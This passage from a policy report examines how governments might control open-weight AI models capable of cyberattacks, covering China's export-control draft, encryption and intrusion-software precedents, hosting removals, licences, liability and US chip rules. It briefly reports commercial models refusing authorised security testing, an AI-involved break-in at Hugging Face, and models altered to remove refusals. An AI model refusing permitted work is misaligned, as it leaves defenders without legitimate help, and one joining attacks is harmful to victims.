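An interim registration duty has applied since 16 October and lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. Anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there must first register with the commerce ministry, giving the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. The duty also applies when a foreign owner takes control of a company that holds the technology.

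On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about this. If the account is right, both completed the process within a week, which suggests that the ministry wanted to reassure the industry. A week is very little time to test a model for dangerous cyber abilities, and the information the ministry requires for registration is mostly commercial.

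### Misuse prevention or industrial policy?

The ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its reasons for the draft, and some of the provisions fit that aim. A ban on exporting tools for malicious code has an obvious security purpose. The exemption for hosted services also makes sense as a safeguard, because a company that runs its own model can monitor customers and cut them off. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing by showing how AI could strengthen cyberattacks.

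Most of the list is easier to explain as a way to protect Chinese industry and state secrets. The same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies, and its AI entries include chip design and the fast connections inside computing clusters. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says updating the catalogue helps keep China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also mentions protecting core technologies, alongside national security.

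The draft's treatment of open-source releases is the best evidence that preventing misuse is not its main aim. It is stricter about a private sale to a single identifiable customer than about publication, which makes a model available to every attacker at once. A rule written to prevent misuse would be strictest about publication. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Commerce Ministry spokesperson presents automatic licences for open-source technology as support for an open-source "ecosystem".

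The effect of the controls will depend largely on how Chinese officials classify a general model that is also good at hacking. Z.ai has used its own models to find flaws in open-source software, so GLM-5.3 could reasonably count as technology that helps find vulnerabilities. It would then be restricted, but Z.ai could presumably still publish it with an automatic licence, so little would change for attackers. If officials instead treated its ability to write exploits as malicious-code technology, developers could not export similar models at all, which would end the publication of China's strongest models.

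China's government may not have decided whether to restrict the release of open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in July President Xi Jinping called both for open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese open models bring the country goodwill and customers and put pressure on expensive American rivals. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Webster thinks that a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change their minds. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

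### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control the export of something people can copy for free. Until the mid-1990s, it classified strong encryption software as a weapon, because intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Companies could usually export only products with weak keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

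Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called PGP, which spread over the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book, which people could legally take abroad and scan.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department said he would need a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence restrained speech before it took place. They found the government's scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited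 discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not provide adequate court review.

The ruling in Bernstein's case has little formal authority, though people often cite it as proof that code is speech. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code if they notified officials, and the court never issued a new decision. The original judges had also declined to say whether their reasoning applied to object code, the form of a program that machines run and people can hardly read.

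Weights resemble object code in this respect. Researchers learn from them, but nobody reads billions of numbers as a statement of ideas, so a court could accept Bernstein's argument and still allow the government to restrict weights. The procedural part of the ruling applies to weights more easily. If weights count as speech, a licensing scheme for publishing them would probably need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would be a poor model for such a scheme because its ban was open-ended and its reasons were unexplained.

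In practice, encryption software and model weights are most alike after publication. PGP and GLM-5.2 both became impossible to recall once enough people had copies, and in both cases foreign developers could supply what American companies were not allowed to sell. The two differ greatly before publication, because a student could write Snuffle alone, whereas building a leading AI model takes a wealthy company. The government therefore has only a few AI developers to deal with and can identify them before they publish anything.

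Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, and restricting it made ordinary users less safe. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick them into using those keys. Controls on AI models would also harm defenders, who would lose tools for finding flaws, but they would at least keep some offensive ability from attackers.

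### Controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the roughly forty countries that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control hacking tools more directly. They added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They were responding to companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

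Security researchers objected that the wording also described their own work. To report a flaw properly, a researcher often has to explain how to exploit it, which can mean sending intrusion technology to a software maker in another country. BIS proposed American rules in May 2015 and received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, an event meant to get flaws fixed, because of the legal complications.

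The United States renegotiated with its partners, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. BIS did not issue its own rules until October 2021. These added an exception that lets companies send many security tools to most countries without a licence, and they took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so a control on AI models that took that long to fix would be out of date long before it worked properly.

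AI models raise the same drafting problem. The wording of China's proposed restriction on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery fits legitimate research at least as well as the 2013 wording did. Exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks would suit a hosted service or a private transfer, because the supplier can ask what the customer intends. With published weights, exempt and restricted users would download the same files, and nobody would check who qualified for the exemption.

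The comparison with spyware fails in two other ways. Spyware companies sell to a small number of customers, mostly governments, so a licensing officer can examine each buyer. The Wassenaar wording also applies to systems specially designed for intrusion, which would hardly cover a general model that also writes business software. Even if it did, the Wassenaar lists exclude software in the public domain, as American rules do, and the free hacking toolkit Metasploit stayed available throughout.

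### Requiring a licence to publish

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For model weights, the last chokepoint is just before the developer uploads them. BIS could try to regulate at that point by requiring developers to get a licence before first publishing any model above a certain level of cyber capability.

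The exemption for published technology already has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled until its publisher notifies officials, and since 2020 BIS has required a licence to post certain files for making guns on automated machines. A similar exception for weights would let officials examine a model while it was still only on the developer's servers. It would also turn a system for judging foreign recipients into one for approving publication at home. The president declined to create such an approval system in the executive order of June 2026, and it would invite the constitutional challenge that Bernstein began.

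An American exception would do little about Chinese models. BIS could revive the idea behind the Diffusion Rule and claim authority over any model trained on American chips, wherever the developer is. But it would have to prove which chips the developer had used and find a way to punish a company that may have no business in the United States.

The Chinese government has much more power over these companies. Its registration system can already give the commerce ministry notice of some releases, and officials could replace automatic licences for open-source models with a review of their cyber capabilities. The review would have to take place before the weights were published, because the government's draft exempts anything already public.

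## Hosting sites, licences and bans on use

After publication, an open-weight model usually passes through companies that a government can find. Hosting sites distribute the file, other developers adapt it, cloud companies run it, and businesses build it into products. An order to any of them can make the model harder to get or less attractive to use, but it does not affect people who already have a copy and run it themselves.

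### From upload to user

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that developers around the world could then use, copy, modify and distribute the largest open-weight model so far. If the American government had decided the next day that the model was too dangerous, it would have had little power over Moonshot, a Chinese company. It could have tried to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the model's page, but it could not have done the same with ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

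Removing a model's original page would also leave altered versions online. Users fine-tune a model, merge it with others, or quantize it (store its weights less precisely to save memory), then upload the result as a new model. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A hosting site can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of files, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. To find renamed and altered versions, the site would have to rely on what uploaders disclose or compare weights across its collection, which at Hugging Face contains over three million models, according to the company's *Hub documentation*.

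Some altered versions come from well-known companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face used a quantized version of GLM-5.2, published by Nvidia, to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models. An order naming only Z.ai's file would not have covered Nvidia's. Other versions are hard to see because they are built into products. The coding company Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) warns that such derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

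| Stage | Who could receive an order | What it could achieve | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before upload | The developer | Keep the weights private | Developers in countries that do not cooperate |
| The original page | The hosting site | End the easiest downloads | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Altered versions | Hosting sites and uploaders | Remove versions of known origin | Renamed versions and private copies |
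| Mirrors | Each operator that officials can find | Slow the model's spread | File-sharing networks with no central operator |
| Hosted inference | The company running the model | Cut off its customers at once | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| A private machine | The user, once identified | Stop one person | Every other copy |

### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the wording. Hugging Face can remove such content and suspend the uploader's account, and the uploader can complain. The company may also moderate models case by case for risks its policy does not list, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria or procedure for doing so.

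Hugging Face's ban on generating malicious code clearly covers a model built to produce malware, but it is harder to apply to a general model such as GLM-5.3. If Hugging Face read the ban broadly, it would have to remove many of the best coding models, probably including the one it used to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, has long had a similar problem with exploits that security researchers publish. GitHub says its restrictions on such material are temporary where feasible and not meant to remove it permanently. It also recommends that researchers label potentially harmful content, and it lets them appeal. Temporary restrictions suit a model less well than they suit an exploit for one flaw. The exploit becomes less dangerous as people install the patch, but the model can go on to write exploits for other flaws.

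Gating downloads is a less drastic measure than removing a model. On Hugging Face, a developer can require users to log in, share their username and email address, and accept terms before they download a model. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. This gives the developer a list of users, but an email address is weak proof of identity, and an approved user can pass the file on. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on BitTorrent. Checking passports would deter more people from leaking a model, but a single leak would still be enough to make the weights freely available.

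Labels and scans do even less against attackers. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag that warns users about violent or sexual content but does not stop them from accessing it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says in *Hugging Face* that the site also shows security scan results before a download. These scans protect the person downloading the model by looking for malicious code hidden in the file, but they don't measure how well the model could be used to attack someone else.

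Users can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that each report opens a public discussion. Reporting a dangerous model could therefore prompt people to download it before it is removed.

### Removals on record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a hosting site removing a general-purpose model because of its hacking ability. The known removals were over other harms, but they give some idea of how an order would work in practice.

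Hugging Face took down several models that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing, but left up similar models of President Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found. A co-founder of the company justified one removal partly by citing the terms of separate software that the model depended on. Licence terms can therefore give a hosting site grounds to remove a model, even if they do not deter the uploader.

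Another deleted model, goober2, tried to give a remote computer control of any machine that loaded it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* suggests that the model may have come from security researchers. This was an easier case than GLM-5.3 because the danger was ordinary malicious code in the file.

Removal has also led people to preserve what a site was about to delete. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. Uploaders had a short time before the removals began, and users organised to archive the models. 404 Media later found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Sexual images of celebrities violate Hugging Face's policy too, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there made to produce them. A leading language model has far more users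 than most of these models had, so more people would probably be willing to preserve it. A removal order would work best if issued within hours of publication and without advance notice, so officials would need to recognise the danger almost immediately.

### Model cards, terms of use and licences

A developer can attach three kinds of document to a model. A model card describes the model, its tests and its known risks. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, such as writing malware. A licence sets the legal conditions for using, changing and sharing the files. Some licences, including the Responsible AI Licences that Hugging Face promotes, require anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to impose the same restrictions on the next user. In theory, the restrictions then bind everyone who later uses the model.

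*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 85 per cent stated a licence, but only 21 per cent had an acceptable-use policy. Three quarters of the cards had some safety information, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer had tested. The amount of safety information depended mainly on the developer and hardly at all on the model's popularity.

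Sixty-one per cent of the models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow use for almost any purpose. The standard definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use. A developer that chooses one of these licences and also publishes a list of forbidden uses therefore gives users conflicting terms. Alibaba has done this with Qwen, and neither the model cards nor the licences mention its usage policy.

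Even a clearly worded policy may not be enforceable. An open-source licence grants permission, so it can take effect without the user's agreement, but a separate list of prohibitions usually binds users only if they agree to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Copyright may not help, because it protects works by human authors, and the weights are produced by a training procedure. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will seldom find out that someone has broken the terms.

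Licence terms that restrict use influence companies that have lawyers, customers and a reputation to lose. An attacker who is risking prison for breaking into computers will hardly worry about a licence. GLM-5.3's MIT licence does not prohibit using the model for attacks. Some Chinese developers have begun to add conditions, but the ones the House Homeland Security Committee describes require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which protects the developer's income.

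Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache licence for AI models to include an acceptable-use policy. They would also have users acknowledge safety information before downloading, and have model cards list the earlier models a new one came from. Hosting sites would remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. Requiring consent at the download page would make the terms easier to enforce against a business. The disclosure of origins may be more useful to a regulator, because an order covering altered versions needs a way to identify them. However, someone who alters a model for criminals has no reason to disclose its origin truthfully.

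### Who should pay for an attack

The victim of a cyberattack has no contract with the people who made or distributed the model used in it. The victim could sue them for negligence, but Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says there is no precedent for holding a company liable because its open-weight model enabled a large attack. The victim would generally have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss.

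Proving causation would be especially difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, using an open-source tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the banks sued, DeepSeek could argue that the toolmaker had turned a general model into a means of attack. The toolmaker could answer that the tool was meant for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. Both could argue that the attacker had committed an independent crime and would have used another model if DeepSeek's had not been available.

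Assigning responsibility for an attack would be even harder if somebody had altered the model. The developer would blame the person who removed the refusals, but that person could point out that some models build exploits without alteration, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests. The best evidence of which version the attacker used, and how much it helped, would probably be on the attacker's machine.

European law makes some of this easier for victims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that a defect caused the damage. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it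 compensates only individuals, so a bank could not claim under it. A court might also decide that a criminal's effective use of a model does not by itself make the model defective.

A government could instead make hosts liable, since they are easier to identify and often have money. In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). No host can honestly guarantee that a language model is secure, so this might have worked like a ban. The rule would not have helped the victim of an attacker who ran the model privately.

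### The July 2026 debate over Chinese models

The hosting order was one of several measures the administration considered in 2025 and then dropped. Others included an official warning against Chinese models, supply-chain rules, and adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

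The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of restrictions. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale, covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

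The Entity List controls what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a published model sends the company very little. Adding a company to the list would therefore restrict use of its models less than this debate suggested. Z.ai was already on the list, under its other name, Zhipu, when Nvidia adapted GLM-5.2 and Hugging Face used it, although Axios writes that listing a company would effectively cut off American access to its models without a licence. A ban on use would need a different legal basis, such as sanctions that forbid Americans to deal with the company at all.

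Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend ordinary distillation and say the law should deal separately with unlawful copying.

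According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the letter had 235 signatories by early August. They included Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which signed somewhat later. Many had a direct interest in the outcome. Hugging Face and GitHub distribute open models, the cloud companies earn money by running them, and DoorDash was using Kimi for some internal tasks. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Amodei, also opposed a ban.

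The letter never mentions China, although the models officials were discussing were Chinese. An expert said in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general. The signatories defended openness as a whole and so avoided the narrower question of whether American companies should use models from Z.ai or Moonshot. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

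On the day of the letter, the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. But it backed off after the industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had listed no Chinese developer over distillation.

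Members of Congress have concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying these models and software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It would also cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging, which would close the loophole for renamed models if officials could establish a model's origin. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

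In November, officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two days after the story, the House committees published their report, which cautions American firms against Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). American businesses are still allowed to use them, and in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

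### Would a ban stop attackers?

The House committees worry mainly about what a Chinese model might do to the company using it, through hidden behaviour or growing dependence on the supplier. A ban on use could reduce those risks, because the people it is meant to protect are the ones who would obey it. It would do much less to prevent cyberattacks. Amodei's objection that the criminals are rarely legitimate American businesses applies here. The technology reporter Tony Peng also argued that attackers abroad would download the models anyway.

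MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the best case for a ban despite this objection. MacCarthy would ban only models that fail a safety assessment, not all open or Chinese models. Governments also prohibit guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some criminals ignore the law. An American order could apply to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so attackers would have to look for a banned model on illegal markets or abroad. Ordinary companies would not use it.

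This would create obstacles for some attackers. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 18 H100 chips. An attacker without such equipment would have to rent it, and might find that American cloud companies refused to run the model. An unskilled attacker who could not find an easy download might give up. But a smaller model can run on a single machine, and a determined group needs to find only one copy. MacCarthy's own list of what is already for sale on the dark web includes cyberattack capabilities, and many of the likely buyers therefore know where to look.

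A ban on use would also restrict defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more likely to obey it. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models regularly refuse authorised security work, such as reproducing an exploit on a system the tester has permission to attack, and says running open-weight models locally is the only reliable way to do it. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers overall is a separate dispute.

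The case for a ban is therefore stronger for a newly published model that has few copies and needs expensive hardware than for a small model that many people have already downloaded. It is also stronger if other countries join in. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts and users, and proposes cooperation with China, with access to the American market as leverage. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise suggests admitting a model to the American market only if it passes safety tests. That would give a Chinese company with American customers a reason to get its model tested before publishing the weights, but a company that did not need those customers could ignore the condition.

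## Control over computing power

Anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, but training and running the model takes physical machines. AI developers use specialised chips called accelerators, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sastry and colleagues that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This means officials can find a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to serve a customer, and both can count the chips.

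Control over computing power helps a government regulate the training of AI models much more than the running of them. Training a leading model occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and only a few companies can afford it. Controls on training can therefore delay the next open-weight model, but they do nothing about a model that is already public, which anyone whose computer has enough memory can run.

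### How much hardware a published model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a user normally has to fit its weights into the memory of one or more accelerators. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, but quantization can shrink it to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the user needs at least 18 of them. At two bytes per weight, the user would need 70. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a long attack produces a great deal of text.

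A model with 20 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs 10 gigabytes of memory, which is less than many gaming graphics cards have.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Least hardware | Who might notice the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 20 billion weights | 10 gigabytes | One home graphics card | Nobody |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 gigabytes | One H100 | A cloud company, if the user rents the chip |
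| Kimi K3 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 H100s | A cloud company, or whoever sold the user the machines |

A rule for cloud companies would mainly affect people who want to run the largest models and don't own suitable machines. That group includes small criminal gangs, but also most universities, start-ups and security firms. The rule would miss hobbyists with a graphics card and state hacking units with their own data centres.

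A patient user can also get around the memory limit by keeping the weights in a computer's ordinary memory and running the model on its main processor. This is slower. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors. An attacker who leaves a model to search source code for flaws over several days may not mind the delay, but it would matter more during a break-in because defenders would have more time to react.

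### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The aim was to stop foreigners from using American cloud services for cyberattacks and to give investigators records to work with, according to the text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

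A cloud company would first have had to find out whether a new customer was foreign, or had a foreign owner with real control or at least a quarter of the shares. It would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would then have checked the customer's identity, through documents or other means, before opening the account. Each company would have set its own procedures for customers it could not verify, including when to refuse them, watch them more closely or close their accounts. It would have kept the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have had the same duties, which would also have applied to free trials.

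The proposal also included reports to the government about the training of large models that could help with cyberattacks, for instance by discovering vulnerabilities.

The rule never took effect. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that it rested on two presidential orders. One was President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded. The other was an order on malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed in January 2021, which BIS lists as the basis for know-your-customer rules. AGORA still recorded the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

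Even if Commerce revived it, the proposal would have a large gap for open-weight models. It covers only services on which customers can run software they choose. That would include renting a bare machine and installing Kimi K3 on it, but probably not hosted inference, where the customer only sends requests. If so, an attacker could use a model that needs 18 accelerators without renting any or passing an identity check under this rule.

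Other attackers would get around the proposal in simpler ways. The duties end once a company has verified that a customer and its owners are American, so they would not stop an American criminal. Someone who breaks into another customer's cloud account would appear in the records as that customer. The proposal also covered only American services and their resellers. Gomes cites a count of 30 countries whose public cloud regions offer graphics chips.

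The loss of privacy would fall mostly on honest customers. To find foreign customers, a company has to question everybody, and a dated list of the internet addresses a person worked from reveals a lot about them. The proposal would have required companies to protect these records, for example with encryption, and to limit who could see them. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by requiring checks only on customers who rent many accelerators at once. That would exempt most users and still cover Kimi K3, but it would not cover any model that fits on one chip.

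A narrower duty of this kind does exist. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of certain AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition is that the recipient must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). This condition protects the export controls on chips, so it is aimed at banned organisations rather than hackers in general.

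### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that American controls therefore did not stop foreign data centres from serving customers who could not have bought the chips.

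The US government has tried to address this gap several times. After it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it asked chip sellers to look harder at cloud companies that showed warning signs, according to the National Law Review. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Later guidance stated that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

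BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on 19 November 2026, regulates remote access itself. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides each application individually. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

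"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because the rule adds together the TPP of data centres that are linked to work as one.

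A limit of this size is meant to restrict training. At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that California's law uses as its threshold. Smaller training projects are still possible within the limit, since the same 750 chips could have trained gpt-oss-120b in just under four months. Running a published model takes far less hardware. The 18 H100s that hold Kimi K3 total about 284,000 TPP, or 2.4 per cent of the limit.

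What BIS will count towards the total is not entirely clear. TechPowerUp says the total covers every accelerator in the facility, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats it as the computing power that the restricted customers can use. On TechPowerUp's reading, even a small Chinese customer of a large data centre could trigger the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the counting method in their comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

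The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, but not systems that generate text, images, video or code. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass them on. American companies are exempt from that part if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

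BIS lists cyber-espionage and cyberattacks among its reasons for the rule, along with weapons development and disinformation. But whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its owners are and how much computing power it rents, regardless of how it uses that power. A Chinese hospital group would need a licence to train a large model, while a criminal gang could rent 18 accelerators without one.

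### Will the rule slow open-weight models?

The rule could still affect cyberattacks indirectly, because the strongest open-weight models have come mainly from Chinese companies. If those companies have less computing power for training, their models may fall further behind closed models, and defenders would have more time to prepare.

There is little evidence for this hope so far. Chinese developers have worked under chip controls since 2022, and Gomes points out that DeepSeek still published its R1 model in January 2025. By AISI's estimates, the lag in cyber capability has shortened since then. It might have shortened faster without the controls, but nobody can check this.

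The controls have also leaked badly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells the underlying data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each chip and its share of the cooling takes about 1.5 kilowatts. American prosecutors have documented much smaller cases, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months.

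Access appears to have tightened in the autumn of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that a rule due to take effect in ten days set Nvidia's partners a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give controls on remote access a stronger legal basis. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expect the act or a similar measure to advance, and warn that badly designed restrictions would damage American interests.

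Even if the new rule works, it will restrict Chinese companies that keep their models closed as much as those that publish them, and it does not restrict American developers of open-weight models. BIS could make better use of the rule by requiring, as a condition of a licence, that any company renting American chips to train a model have the model tested for cyber capability before publishing it. That would give the United States some influence over a foreign release while the weights are still private, which its testing framework does not provide.

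### Distillation

A developer with too few chips can make up part of the shortage through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. This saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already gone through the long process of finding out which answers work. The weaker developer still needs a good base model and enough chips to train it.

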